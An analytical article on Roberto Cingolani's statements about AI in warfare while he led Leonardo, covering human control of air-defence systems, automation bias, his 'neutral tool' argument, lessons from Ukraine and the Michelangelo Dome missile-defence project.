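# Roberto Cingolani on artificial intelligence in defence and warfare

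## Cingolani, Leonardo and the question of human control

Roberto Cingolani, an Italian physicist born in Milan in 1961, ran Leonardo, Italy's largest defence company, from May 2023 to May 2026. In that role he spoke often about artificial intelligence in war, including what drones had changed in Ukraine, how software might help defend a city against missiles, and whether a machine should ever fire on its own. Kington (2026), in *Outgoing Leonardo boss touts ‘Michelangelo Dome,’ cyber tack as key achievements*, reported that he counted the Michelangelo Dome, an AI-assisted air-defence project, among the main results of his tenure. Lorenzo Mariani is now Leonardo's chief executive, and Romano (2026), in *Un'industria europea più integrata e più forte*, describes him arguing on CNN for a stronger and more integrated European defence industry.

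People listened to Cingolani partly because he ran Leonardo, which makes helicopters, military aircraft, radars and other electronics, drones, space equipment and cyber-security systems. The company employs roughly 60,000 people and had revenue of nearly €18 billion in 2024. The Italian state is the dominant shareholder, with about 30% of the shares, and the government nominated Cingolani in April 2023. When he said what a weapon should or should not do by itself, he was therefore speaking as the head of a firm that builds such weapons and answers in large part to a government that also buys them and negotiates over their legal limits.

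The other reason was his past. In 2005 he became the first scientific director of the Italian Institute of Technology (IIT), a research centre in Genoa best known abroad for iCub, a humanoid robot that other laboratories have adopted. In Telos' *The dream man* (2016), he said that he was managing 1,470 researchers with an average age of 34, and that "the political-social role of a scientist is very important". In 2019 he moved to Leonardo as chief technology and innovation officer, in charge of its cyber and AI programmes. In February 2021 Mario Draghi, then forming a government of national unity, made him minister for ecological transition, a post covering energy and the environment. A local headline, VareseNews' *Roberto Cingolani alla Transizione ecologica, finalmente l’uomo giusto al posto giusto* (2021), welcomed him as the right man in the right place at last. He left office in October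 2022 and returned to Leonardo seven months later to lead the company.

### Robots and ethics in the Genoa years

Cingolani had views on intelligent machines well before he joined the defence company Leonardo in 2019. He set them out most fully in an interview with the Italian Catholic news agency AgenSIR, *Artificial intelligence. Cingolani (IIT), robotics is mankind’s ally*. The interview is undated, but he was still scientific director in Genoa, so it predates the move and is probably from around 2018.

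He told the agency that no technology could give a machine human self-consciousness or emotions, and he left such predictions to novelists and film-makers. Robots make decisions by following algorithms and calculating probabilities, he said, and they lack the biochemistry behind human creativity and unpredictability. He said technology was neutral in itself but could "become harmful in the hands of a fool". He worried that this technical revolution was happening within a single generation, when earlier ones had taken several, and that AI might reach amateurs before anyone had properly worked through its results.

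Cingolani's answer was an ethical, legal and cultural framework, which he admitted did not yet exist. Engineers could not write it alone, so he wanted politicians, entrepreneurs, moral philosophers, theologians and teachers to help. He did not want anyone to slow down in the meantime, and said technology should advance even faster if it could, within the framework. But if engineers speed up while the framework is still being drafted, the machines will be ready before the rules meant to govern them.

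Cingolani mentioned weapons once in the conversation, when asked whether a robot might surpass and replace human intelligence. He replied that natural stupidity worried him more than the artificial kind. Anyone can stop a machine by pushing a button, he said, but it is much harder to stop the people in charge of nuclear weapons. He has a point, since no computer has yet started a war, but his argument assumes that somebody is standing next to the button, understands what the machine is doing and has time to press it. That is usually true for a factory robot but may not be for a weapon.

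He was firmer still at an economics festival in Trento on 1 June 2018, where he shared the stage with iCub. Robots could do extraordinary things, he said, "but human beings will always perform better", according to Provincia di Trento's *Interview with a robot, assessing artificial intelligence with Roberto Cingolani* (2018). He based this on efficiency, arguing that people have evolved to make complicated things simple, whereas a machine must measure and calculate every parameter before it acts, which uses a great deal of energy. For that reason, he said, machines are not intelligent; they "just perform very well". His claim that humans will always perform better was bold in 2018 and looks worse now. It was already wrong about speed, because navies had for decades used guns that automatically track and shoot at incoming missiles, which no crew could do quickly enough by hand.

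Cingolani seems to have left no remark of his own from this period specifically on military robots. The closest source is *Sviluppi della robotica e della roboetica* (2017), a joint opinion on robots by two Italian advisory bodies, the national bioethics committee (Comitato Nazionale di Bioetica) and the national committee for biosecurity, biotechnology and life sciences (CNBBSV). Cingolani was one of its coordinators, gave evidence to the working group as an expert and supplied the pictures. He missed his committee's vote on 17 July 2017 but endorsed the opinion afterwards. The opinion also echoes his language. He had said at a Vatican conference on humans and humanoids that robotics would need rules and that people would have to "metabolise" innovation, as reported in LabParlamento's *Risoluzione del Parlamento Europeo sulle linee guida del fenomeno*, and one of the opinion's section headings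 uses the noun form of that verb.

The working group included many lawyers and philosophers, so its chapter on military robots cannot be read as Cingolani's own words. He did put his name to it, however, and its tone is much more worried than that of his interviews. The committees acknowledged the advantages of military robots: fewer soldiers in danger, and machines that do not tire, lose concentration or feel fear. They thought a humanoid killer robot was technically unlikely, and pointed out that a smart bomb already follows a target and destroys it. It does not, however, decide to launch itself or choose the enemy.

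The committees were more concerned about the step after that. The law of armed conflict requires a fighter to tell civilians from soldiers and to use no more force than the aim requires. The committees doubted that anyone could program a machine to make such judgements, which include telling an attack from a surrender or a child from an adult. They wrote that it is easier to program a destructive reaction than to build in something that inhibits it. They also argued that a robot can at best be "responsive", never "responsible", and that the more a weapon does by itself, the harder it becomes to reconstruct who in the chain of command answers for a given death. They concluded that states urgently needed an additional protocol to the Geneva Convention to regulate and limit autonomous weapons. Some states, including the Vatican, already wanted a complete ban, but the committees did not call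 for one.

Six years before he became head of Leonardo, Cingolani had endorsed a call for a treaty limiting weapons of this kind. The chapter also contains an idea close to the one he later promoted as "bullets and bytes", that war is fought with data as well as weapons. The committees observed that a hacker with only a piece of software could stop a country's traffic lights, railway points, dams and power-station safety systems, and might kill more people than many intelligent weapons.

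### One air-defence battery, four arrangements

Much of the later argument about Cingolani depends on a few terms that people use loosely. The example of an air-defence battery covers most of them. The battery has a radar, a computer, a launcher with interceptor missiles and a small crew. Its radar picks up something small and slow heading for a power station, which may be an attack drone or a light aircraft with a broken radio.

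When the computer has the smallest role, it only advises. It merges the radar track with camera images, estimates that the object is a drone, puts it at the top of a list of threats and perhaps recommends an interceptor. The officer then decides what to do and gives the order. Software that sorts data, ranks threats or suggests actions but leaves the decision to a person is called a decision-support system.

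A computer connected to a launcher can operate with different degrees of human control. With a human in the loop, the computer picks the target and aims, but fires only after an officer approves. With a human on the loop, it picks the target and fires by itself while an officer watches the screen, ready to abort. The battery is fully autonomous if the crew switches it on and goes to the shelter, leaving nobody to watch it.

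These cases differ in what happens if the officer faints. The drone gets through in the first two, while in the last two the battery shoots down the target, even if it is a light aircraft.

An autonomous weapon system, as the term is used here, is a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. This is close to the United States Department of Defense's wording, and the International Committee of the Red Cross uses a similar definition. A battery with a human on the loop qualifies, since it will attack unless someone intervenes, and arguably so does a landmine. Whether the machine is conscious or understands anything is irrelevant under this definition. The British defence ministry once preferred a much stricter one, which required an autonomous system to understand higher-level intent, and no weapon met it. Cingolani's claim that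 machines will never be conscious would nearly rule out autonomous weapons under the British definition, but it does not affect whether a weapon counts as autonomous under the American one.

The terms also vary between documents. The Comitato Nazionale di Bioetica and CNBBSV classed the drones of 2017 as "on the loop", meaning that an operator controlled them more or less closely, and reserved "out of the loop" for armed robots still being designed. They also noted that Israel's Iron Dome and the American Phalanx gun were already built to identify incoming rockets or missiles and respond automatically. Offensive weapons have since become more autonomous too. In July 2026 Bassani (2026), in *Il capitalismo ha armato le macchine contro di noi*, discussed a June *New Scientist* article on fully autonomous drones that had killed soldiers for the first time. Mariarosaria Taddeo, who teaches digital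 ethics and defence technologies at Oxford, told Bassani that the news was no surprise because states and arms companies had worked so hard to automate the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.

### What happens when time is short

The four arrangements are distinct in principle, but the same battery may be capable of all of them, and the crew chooses one with a setting. How much difference the setting makes depends on how much time the crew has to act.

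Suppose the drone flies at 50 metres per second, the radar detects it at ten kilometres, and the battery must fire before it comes within two. The officer has 160 seconds. She can study the camera image, telephone the nearest airfield and ask a colleague, so approving the shot is a real decision. If twenty drones arrive together and she deals with them one at a time, she has eight seconds for each. If the attacker instead uses missiles flying at 300 metres per second, she has less than half a minute for a single missile and a little over one second each for twenty.

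At eight seconds per drone, the officer is still formally in the loop because the battery waits for her approval. But she only has time to look at the computer's verdict, so her approval adds little to it. This leads to what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it. The tendency gets stronger when the computer has been right two hundred times in a row, and when the officer knows that hesitating may mean losing the power station. The on-the-loop arrangement has the same problem. If the battery fires three seconds after it classifies a target, the abort switch is useful only to someone who can spot a mistake and react within that time.

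Decision-support software can also reduce human control. An officer who sees only the top five entries on a threat list has left the choice of those five to the software. For this reason, the debate about human control covers decision support as well as weapons that fire by themselves. A report that the Italian peace-research institute Archivio Disarmo prepared for the foreign ministry, MAECI (2025), discusses decision-support software in its chapter on human control, right after autonomous weapons.

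Campaigners and diplomats use the phrase "meaningful human control" for the demand that a person understand each attack and be able to decide whether it goes ahead, rather than approve it as a formality. The British organisation Article 36 brought the phrase into use in 2013. Many governments like it, partly because it is vague enough for them to agree on, but how much control is enough remains in dispute.

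The most practical account of human control comes from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) explain that control is difficult because an autonomous weapon is triggered by its surroundings, so the user who switches it on does not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. They list three things people can control: the live connection between operator and machine, which lets the operator approve or abort an attack; the weapon's settings, such as which kinds of target it may attack, over what area and for how many hours; and the environment, for instance by keeping civilians out of the zone while the weapon is on.

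Humans can therefore keep control of the battery even when the officer has no time to judge each missile, but they have to exercise it earlier. Someone has to decide beforehand that the battery may fire only at objects above a certain speed, inside a certain corridor, and after the aviation authority has closed the airspace. Boulanin and colleagues propose a legal standard under which the user must be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects and able to limit them. A crew might meet that standard without touching a button if fast missiles were coming in over a closed corridor. It would be much harder with slow drones near a working airport, because the settings cannot distinguish a drone from a light aircraft, so somebody has to look.

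## AI as a neutral tool and the lessons of Ukraine, 2023 to autumn 2025

Cingolani had been running Leonardo for five months when he presented his strategy to an Italian parliamentary defence committee on 25 October 2023. "It's not just bullets, but bytes," he said, according to Defense News' *Bytes, bullets and broader horizons* (2023). He promised to defend the traditional business, but he wanted Leonardo to do much more in computing and cyber-security, and he named Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM as competitors. He said the company was on a "forced march" toward digital technology and was making a "digital twin" of every product, which is a computer model that engineers can test and change before they work on the real machine. He oversaw the cyber work himself, while his co-general manager, Lorenzo Mariani, handled traditional defence. UNDEF's *El director saliente de Leonardo destaca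 la Cúpula de Miguel Ángel* reports that at his last press conference Cingolani warned Mariani, by then his successor, not to change his strategies.

In 2023 the slogan described what Leonardo ought to sell. Within two years he was using it to describe war itself.

### Cyber-safe from the design stage

Cingolani complained that cyber-security usually comes too late. At ComoLake, a technology conference on Lake Como, he said on 6 October 2023 that people buy a computer and then download the antivirus. "The starting point is wrong," he added, according to Leonardo's *Roberto Cingolani at ComoLake2023, "AI is a strategic resource to invest in"* (2023). He wanted manufacturers to build the protection in from the beginning, and he told the defence committee the same later that month. In *Documento Programmatico Pluriennale '23-'25*, slides for another hearing, Mariani (2023) listed built-in protection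 among the company's aims and complained that Italy's military investment in cyber-security was fragmented and too small.

The case is easy to make for an arms company, because an intruder could blind or divert its weapons through their communications links. A drone receives commands by radio, and an air-defence battery may get its radar picture over a network. The crew cannot fix such a weakness during an attack.

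He was less clear about how to protect systems already in use. 9Colonne's *Cingolani* reports that he told a defence summit in Rome in December 2025, "The best defense is stopping an attack before it reaches you," and added that at the perimeter it is already too late. This might mean noticing an attacker's preparations and warning the likely victims, or it might mean breaking into the attacker's computers first, which is legally a far more serious step. In the same speech he recommended "zero-trust" architectures, networks that check every user and device each time they request access. Engineers design such networks on the assumption that intruders will sometimes get inside, so his own advice implies that defenders can still act after the perimeter has failed.

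He applied the same thinking to countries. In March 2024 he told the journalist Marco Ferrante that "data are our new currency" and compared cyber-security to a lock or a safe. The interview appeared in *I confini dell'IA* (2024), an issue of *Civiltà delle Macchine*, the magazine of Leonardo's foundation. Three months later he said that a country's power is measured by its supercomputers, storage and cloud capacity, according to Leonardo's *Digital in manufacturing. The revolution for competitiveness* (2024). He had already told Ferrante that Europe was behind in supercomputing, had no cloud of its own and had lost the contest over 5G.

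People usually call this concern data sovereignty, a country's ability to keep its important data on machines it controls. Cingolani mostly illustrated it with civilian examples, such as health records, which can help predict how long somebody will live. The military reason is at least as strong, because an army that keeps its radar data on a foreign company's servers depends on that company's cooperation in wartime. Cingolani also had a commercial interest in raising the concern, because he headed a firm that sells cyber-security.

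### The neutral-tool argument

Cingolani argued against fearing AI in several speeches and interviews, most fully in his conversation with Ferrante, who asked whether anyone could control generative AI. Cingolani answered that the machine will always do what we want. He said it has no instinct for self-preservation, and that people who worry about this are projecting their own phobias on to it. In his view, even a machine that had learned everything would have no interest in deciding anything unless somebody asked it to. He acknowledged that a madman might use the technology to do harm, but said that everything depends on human choice.

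He had given part of the reasoning at ComoLake, where he said that evolution made human beings want to survive and that nothing comparable has happened to machines, which "don't care if you switch them on or off". He concluded that humans and machines are "two species that can never fight each other". In November 2024, at an event held by the newspaper *Domani*, he objected to the word "intelligence". According to Leonardo's summary, he described AI as the ability to process enormous quantities of data very quickly. In January 2025 he said, "Don't fear AI; fear its misuse." Decode39's *Leonardo's CEO on embracing AI and data in the 21st century* reports that he compared AI with the car, which is dangerous in reckless hands and revolutionary in good ones.

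Put in order, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. AI is a tool that processes data very fast, and it is not intelligent.
2. It has no wishes of its own, so it decides nothing unless somebody asks it to.
3. Any harm it does therefore comes from the people who use it.
4. People should fear misuse rather than AI, and the remedy is to educate the users.

Cingolani argued for the first two steps. One can dispute whether they hold for every kind of AI, but they fairly describe the software in an air-defence battery, which has no wish to survive and no opinion about the war. He assumed the third step, which needs the further premise that a thing without wishes cannot itself be the source of a harm, and he offered no support for that premise. A battery can shoot down a light aircraft with a broken radio even if its software has no wishes and its crew is careful and well-meaning.

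The phrase "unless somebody asks it to" has the same weakness. A crew that switches the battery on in the morning has asked it to decide, and it may do so twenty times by evening. Cingolani's statement is true of all twenty decisions, even if nobody looked at the screen all day.

The comparison with the car supports his argument less than he thought. Bad driving causes many accidents, but states did more than educate drivers. They also required seat belts and better brakes, and made people pass a test before driving. Cingolani had used the car to make a different point when he spoke to Ferrante ten months earlier. He said that the car solved the problem of draught animals' dung fouling New York in the late nineteenth century, but went on to produce a third of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. His figure is too high, since all transport together produces about a quarter, but the example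 is a good one. The emissions came from the way the car worked, and careful driving would not have prevented them.

Ferrante noticed this and asked whether technology was then not so neutral. "We must always work to make it neutral," Cingolani replied. This is a better position than the one he had taken in Genoa, that technology is neutral in itself, because it gives the engineer some responsibility for the result. It also fits his demand that products be cyber-safe by design, rather than relying on users to make up for a designer's negligence. But he did not apply the idea to AI, which he again called "only a tool" later in the same interview.

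He had also become impatient with regulation. In Genoa he had called for an ethical and legal framework for robots, but now he compared the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, to a detailed highway code for a place without cars. He said regulatory luxuries were for a peacetime economy, and Europe was in something close to a war economy. The Act exempts systems built purely for military use, so although it may have affected European software companies, it did not prevent Leonardo from building an autonomous weapon.

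Cingolani drew the practical conclusion that the company should build such tools. On 1 March 2024 he said on CNBC's *Squawk Box* that it was now essential for companies and institutions to develop their platforms through digital twins and to "ensure security services based on artificial intelligence and automation", according to Leonardo's *Roberto Cingolani at CNBC, "A change of paradigm for Defence"* (2024). He also called for European investment to create "giants" in the sector, and named space as one of the most important areas for new defence technology. Someone could accept all four steps of the neutral-tool argument and still reject this conclusion, because a tool being harmless by itself is not a reason to put it in a weapon. To justify doing so, he needed a claim about what wars are now like, which he drew from the war in Ukraine.

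### Three lessons from Ukraine

An unsigned summary of Leonardo's industrial plan, printed after the Ferrante interview in Civiltà delle Macchine, draws three lessons from the war. The first concerns the combination of ordinary weapons and digital technology. Ukraine's defenders were using mobile phones, civilian satellites and drones to attack targets that cost thousands of times more than the equipment used against them. None of these devices is much of a weapon alone, but a phone or satellite can locate a vehicle, a communications link can send its position to a drone crew, and the drone can strike within minutes. The summary infers that future forces will need an AI-supported layer connecting aircraft, ships, land vehicles and satellites, with new command systems that can manage autonomous machines.

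In January 2025 Cingolani said, "We are witnessing a war of bullets and bytes," and pointed to the importance of satellites and telecommunications in Ukraine. On this view, data are part of the battlefield, because gun crews no longer know where to aim if an enemy cuts their satellite link.

The second lesson is that military defence is only one part of what Cingolani called "global security". The invasion of Ukraine disrupted supplies of energy and food far from the front, and it brought new threats to computer networks and infrastructure. He repeatedly made this point, on CNBC and in an interview with the newspaper group QN, which Leonardo summarised. He was right that a local war can do damage a long way off. The idea was also good for business. The plan summary reports that analysts expected the markets for cyber-security and space to grow almost twice as fast as defence.

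The third lesson is that no European country can manage alone. According to the summary, the United States spent its 2023 procurement money on 12 military platforms (types of aircraft, ship or land vehicle), while European countries spent theirs on about 30. The average American platform received roughly five times as much money as the average European one. This is a strong argument for joint European projects, but it has little to do with AI.

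By December 2025 Cingolani had gone further and said that "conventional war no longer exists", in Leonardo's *Roberto Cingolani's interview with Fortune Italia* (2025). This is an exaggeration, because Ukraine and Russia were still fighting with artillery and infantry, and data made the shells more accurate without making them unnecessary. His 2023 phrase to parliament, "not just bullets", fits the war in Ukraine better. Also in December 2025, Giuseppe Cossiga, president of the Italian defence industry's federation, raised concerns about supplies for conventional weapons. Carli, Dominelli and colleagues, in *Defence, Crosetto*, report that he told the summit in Rome that a single Swedish company makes the special steel for tank armour for all of Europe, and that manufacturers also need explosives and powder for light ammunition.

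The lessons were also in tension with what he said about AI. Leonardo's *Roberto Cingolani at ICAS 2024* quotes him telling a congress of the International Council of the Aeronautical Sciences that defence must rely on a digital architecture "able to perceive, understand and act across all operational domains". In his neutral-tool argument, machines only process data while people understand and act, but here the system does all three. He may have been speaking loosely, and the architecture presumably includes people. He also wanted the system to work at "a speed of relevance", meaning fast enough to matter, and later made this demand much more specific when he discussed missile defence.

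### Drones that are out of date in a year

Warships and fighter aircraft have to last for decades. Cingolani told the December summit that a cheap drone has a design cycle of little more than a year, that its software needs constant updates, and that cyber-security procedures need review every few months. "In electronics and cyber, you sprint - you don't run a marathon," he said. In September 2024 he had told an industrialists' assembly that people once lived and died without seeing a technological revolution, but may now see three or four in 20 to 30 years (Leonardo's *Cingolani*, 2024).

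His solution was to build the long-lived machine so that its owners can keep replacing the electronics and software inside it. The hardest case is the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), the fighter that Italy, Britain and Japan are developing together. In July 2024 he described it as "a sort of flying supercomputer that governs 40 drones", and said that delivering it within 10 to 12 years would be very challenging, according to Bloomberg's *Leonardo CEO warns new fighter jets may take longer, cost more* (2024). By his own figures, a cheap drone designed in July 2024 will be some ten generations out of date when the fighter arrives. Having 40 drones would also limit human control, because a pilot who divided an hour equally among them would have 90 seconds for each while also flying the aircraft. The computer would therefore do most of the governing.

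Italy had few drones of its own to fly alongside such a fighter. In slides from November 2023, Mariani complained that the country had no strategic programme for national drones. The slides listed air force projects of interest to Leonardo, including €5.2 billion in new funds for GCAP and €25 million for remotely piloted aircraft.

Cingolani responded by forming a partnership with Baykar, the Turkish company whose TB2 drones Ukraine had used against Russian columns in 2022. The two firms signed a memorandum on 6 March 2025, and Leonardo (2025) estimated the European market for unmanned fighters, armed surveillance drones and deep-strike drones at $100 billion over ten years. Baykar's chairman, Selçuk Bayraktar, promised "ethical AI-driven technologies" and "ultimate AI-driven air supremacy", but did not explain what made the technologies ethical. In June Leonardo (2025) announced the joint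 company, LBA Systems, owned equally by the two firms. Janes reported that its first focus would be the Akıncı, a combat drone that already carried Leonardo technology.

In March 2026, Cingolani explained that Baykar builds the aircraft and Leonardo supplies the sensors and what he called the "intelligence systems" (Daily Sabah, *Leonardo, Baykar target April debut for jointly built European drones*, 2026). If a drone misidentifies a tractor as a tank, the error may well start in Leonardo's sensors, even if no user has misused the drone.

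The venture reflected only part of what he had learned from Ukraine. Its first drones were to be medium-sized, European-certified aircraft carrying several hundred kilograms, unlike the improvised machines that had so impressed him. It was also slow. He expected production to begin at Ronchi dei Legionari, in north-eastern Italy, in April 2026. The Italian government approved the venture only in June, fifteen months after the memorandum, which is about as long as he estimated the whole design cycle of a cheap drone to take.

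In July 2025 he presented the drones as a way to help Ukraine, together with five radars that Leonardo and the Italian air-traffic agency were donating to restore civil flight control. He hoped "this damn war" would end and said the company had no plan to open a factory in Ukraine, LaPresse reported from an interview in *Corriere della Sera*. Under Mariani, Leonardo has since turned to a new subsidiary in Kyiv, where it wants to work with Ukrainian firms and test its products in nearly operational conditions, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Leonardo, Mariani's Ukrainian company will focus on drones and connectivity*. If a drone design really lasts about a year, a manufacturer needs quick feedback from users, which is easier to get in Kyiv than in Rome.

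### Profit and the permanent enemy

Leonardo's net profit rose by 63% in 2024. In a 2025 interview with the magazine Monocle, *The CEO of Italy's largest defence company on global instability*, the interviewer remarked that Cingolani was in the strange situation of profiting from global insecurity. "Because we're in defence," Cingolani answered. He said companies had also made money from masks during the pandemic, and "unfortunately, this is life". He added that he hoped one day to sell security tools, infrastructure monitoring and protected communications instead of weapons.

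Cingolani's answer was frank, and his comparison of missile makers to mask makers is fair as far as profit goes. Both sell more when things go badly, and few people think worse of mask makers for it. But a country's missiles, unlike its masks, may endanger its neighbours, who may then buy missiles of their own. That helps the industry but makes everyone less secure. Cingolani did not seem to expect the day without weapons very soon, since he said in the same answer that "there will always be a Putin invading another country".

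That last remark complicates the neutral-tool argument. He had made a similar point to Ferrante in 2024, saying there would always be a Putin or a Kim. If AI is dangerous because of its users, and some users will always be dangerous, then education is not enough, and somebody also has to decide who may have the tool. The Italian government did this when it approved the Baykar venture. According to Reuters' *Italy gives conditional approval to Leonardo-Baykar drones joint venture*, it allowed sales only to countries politically aligned with Europe and NATO, and classified all the drones' technology.

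## The Michelangelo Dome and the order to fire, November 2025 to December 2026

Cingolani's remarks on military AI were mostly general until 27 November 2025, when he presented the Michelangelo Dome at Officine Farneto in Rome to an audience that included Italy's defence minister and military chiefs. The Dome is a planned air and missile defence network in which software would do most of the work between detecting a threat and firing at it. Cingolani explained why he thought people were too slow for that work, and reportedly said which part of it they should keep.

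Leonardo calls the Dome "a complete architecture", meaning a way of connecting radars, satellites, command posts and weapons, many of which countries already own. According to UK Defence Journal, Cingolani said that the hardware was "pretty much okay" but the connections between the machines were missing. He wanted a joint team from Leonardo and the armed forces to design those connections. A country that could not afford American Patriot missiles could connect the missiles it had, provided they could communicate by NATO's rules.

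### From the radar to the launcher

If somebody fires a missile at Rome, satellites with infrared detectors should detect its heat, and radars on land, ships and aircraft should pick it up as it comes within range. The system then merges their data into a single track, a step called data fusion, so that one missile detected by three radars does not appear as three on the screen. The software uses the track to identify the object, work out where it came from and predict where it will land. It then chooses an effector, meaning whatever will act on the threat, such as an interceptor missile, a gun or a jammer. The last step is the order to fire.

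Cingolani wanted AI to do nearly all of this. UK Defence Journal lists sorting, storage, analysis and forecasting among the AI's tasks. Red Hot Cyber's *Leonardo’s Michelangelo Dome* (2025) adds that AI would automatically select the best means of interception, which fits Leonardo's description of a system that automatically coordinates "the most suitable effectors". A person would then only have to give the order to fire.

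Cingolani said the sensors together would produce "hundreds of terabytes per second". This is comparable to all the world's internet traffic, so most of it could never travel to a central computer. Each radar or satellite would have to process its own data and send a short summary, such as a position and a speed. He was surely right that no team of analysts could go through the raw data. But an officer receiving the summaries would see only what several layers of software had selected for her.

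He also wanted to replace the kill chain with a kill web. A traditional air-defence chain links one radar, through one command post, to one launcher. If that launcher is out of missiles, the chain fails, even if a ship offshore has a clear shot. In a web, any sensor can supply a target to any weapon. "It may be a ship, it may be a plane," Cingolani said of the weapon, and compared the web to an orchestra, whose players must keep time together. Shephard Media's *Leonardo unveils plans for Michelangelo air defence dome* quotes him describing "a single dome, which becomes a web".

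Ten radars and ten launchers connected in pairs make ten chains, but a web allows a hundred combinations. Twenty interceptors can be matched one to one with twenty incoming missiles in about 2.4 billion billion ways. Once somebody has decided how to score each pairing, a computer can find the best set of pairings in a fraction of a second, using methods from the 1950s. No crew could do this by hand in time, so there is a good case for automating the step, whether or not one calls the software AI.

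But the same calculation makes it harder for the officer to approve the plan. If she rejects one shot, an interceptor becomes free and the computer may rearrange the other nineteen, leaving her with a different plan from the one she had started to check.

### The 180-second argument

Cingolani's main reason for using AI was speed. He said that the missiles he had in mind travel at five or six kilometres a second and "open up and attack different spots" during the flight. Rome could be under attack within a few hundred seconds of a launch. Today, he said, seven people sit around a table and have 180 seconds to reach a conclusion, which "may work for one missile but not for twenty".

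At the speeds he gave, a warhead covers between 900 and 1,080 kilometres in 180 seconds, roughly the distance from Athens to Rome. Red Hot Cyber also reports a flight time of five to seven minutes to major European capitals. The 180 seconds are therefore presumably the time left to decide after the sensors detect the missile and before the interceptor must launch.

If the seven people assess twenty missiles one at a time, they have nine seconds for each, which is barely enough for one person to read a screen and too little for seven to discuss it. If they split the missiles up, each person would take two or three and have about a minute for each. But nobody would then have a colleague to consult, which was presumably the reason for having seven people.

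Leonardo's customers could also train twenty teams of seven, so that each team had the full 180 seconds for its missile. But the teams would draw on the same stock of interceptors, and two might count on the same launcher while a third missile got through. They would need coordinating, and a computer is much better at that than another team of people. Cingolani's example is therefore a good argument for automating the choice of effector, but a weaker one for automating the order to fire, because a person can approve a plan for all twenty missiles without having drawn it up.

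Earlier detection would also extend the 180 seconds. If better satellites found the missiles 100 seconds sooner, the group would have fourteen seconds for each instead of nine. Cingolani wanted such satellites, and said that whoever owned them would have a capability "that no one else has". Europe had none when he spoke. Forecast International's *Leonardo Unveils "Michelangelo Dome" as Europe's Future Missile and Drone Defense Shield* pointed out that Europe relied on American satellites to track missiles from space, and that the Dome would combine equipment nobody had yet built.

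Almost nothing civilian flies through the atmosphere at five kilometres a second, apart from the occasional returning spacecraft, so an officer who studied such a track for a whole minute would be unlikely to find that it was an airliner. The system could still respond to a false alarm or waste interceptors on decoys, but it is unlikely to kill a planeload of passengers. Human judgement therefore adds least against fast missiles, which also leave the least time for it.

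Cingolani's argument from numbers, but not his argument from speed, applies to drones. As with the battery described earlier, there is time to look properly at a single slow drone but not at a swarm. A mistake with drones can also kill somebody who has nothing to do with the war.

He also wanted the Dome to do more than air defence. EDR Magazine's *Leonardo unveils “Michelangelo Dome”* reports that he listed attacks by ships, submarines and "hostile ground forces" among the threats. The 180-second argument concerns threats that travel at five kilometres a second. Soldiers move far more slowly, and they may surrender or turn out to be refugees, so the argument does not justify hurrying a decision to fire on them.

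### One order for twenty missiles

A rule that a human must give the order could mean at least three things in the attack Cingolani described.

The officer might approve each shot, which is what having a human in the loop ordinarily means. With twenty missiles, she would have nine seconds for each, which makes automation bias more likely.

She might instead approve a batch. The computer shows her twenty tracks from the same region, all heading for Rome, with an interceptor assigned to each. She then has 180 seconds to decide one thing, whether this is an attack, and she may be able to do that well. But she could approve one odd track along with nineteen genuine ones. The software could reduce that risk by setting doubtful tracks aside. If eighteen were clear and two were doubtful, she could spend a minute on the eighteen together and a minute on each of the others. This works only if the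 software rates its confidence accurately, because it will not flag a light aircraft that it has classified as a drone with high confidence.

Or the commanders might set rules beforehand, such as the limits on speed and airspace described earlier for the battery. They would have days to write the rules, consult lawyers and test them in simulations. During the attack the officer would either watch, ready to stop the system, or do nothing. Such a weapon is an autonomous weapon system under the definition given earlier. People still make a decision, but they make it about a type of target, before any particular missile appears.

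The Dome could use all of these arrangements, depending on the threat. A company promising to keep people in control would therefore need to explain which arrangement applies to which threat, and who can switch between them during an attack.

### What he said about control

Cingolani's clearest commitment, that the final order to open fire remains in human hands, is also his least well documented. Red Hot Cyber reports that he emphasised this, but paraphrases him instead of quoting him. UK Defence Journal quotes him at much greater length on the same presentation and includes no such statement. If the paraphrase is accurate, he wanted a human in the loop, since the order would come after the AI had picked the interceptor. The system could not then fire under rules set beforehand, unless the rules themselves count as the final order. It is unclear whether one order may cover twenty missiles.

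Cingolani is quoted directly on supervision, but he was making his usual case for data sovereignty. He said that nobody could expect Amazon or Google to manage the Dome's data, and that Europe needed its own AI because "it has to be supervised by our own person". The remark does imply that somebody supervises the AI. But a person can supervise a system that fires by itself, as an officer on the loop does, so the remark is little evidence of who orders the shot.

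It is also unclear which country this person would work for. Cingolani imagined national "bubbles" of protection joining into one large dome, so an Italian computer might one day recommend that a German battery fire at a missile heading for Austria. In *Why Michelangelo Dome and Gcap have nothing to do with Cingolani's replacement*, Gilli, a professor at the University of St Andrews, compared the Dome to Uber because it would let different owners' equipment work together. Gilli thought this might be technically plausible but doubted that Germany or Britain would join a system whose architecture another country controlled. If each government insisted on approving its own shots, calls between governments would use up some of the time the software had saved.

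Cingolani ended the presentation by talking about ethics. "We won't use unethical AI. Our adversaries don't care," he said, adding that the West needed these technologies if it wanted to respect its own ethical rules.

That last step treats an ethical rule as a reason to use a technology, when such rules are usually a reason to do without one. It makes most sense if AI saves time for the human decision. If people need 150 of the 180 seconds to sort data and compare interceptors, they have 30 left to decide, but if software does that work in ten seconds, they have 170. On this reading, a country that wants to keep a person in charge needs fast software more than an enemy who does not care about that does. The argument is good, although Cingolani did not spell it out, but it depends on the armed forces giving the saved time to the officer. They might just as well use it to fire earlier or to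 handle more targets.

The mention of adversaries, however, suggests a reason to remove human approval. If the enemy's weapons fire without it, each second an officer spends thinking is a disadvantage, and her commanders will be tempted to take her out of the process. Cingolani promised not to give in to this temptation, but he did not define "unethical AI", so it is hard to say what would break his promise. The call he endorsed in 2017, for a treaty limiting autonomous weapons, was much more specific.

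Leonardo's description of the Dome covers detection, prediction and the automatic coordination of weapons, but not who orders them to fire.

### €21 billion and a dismissal

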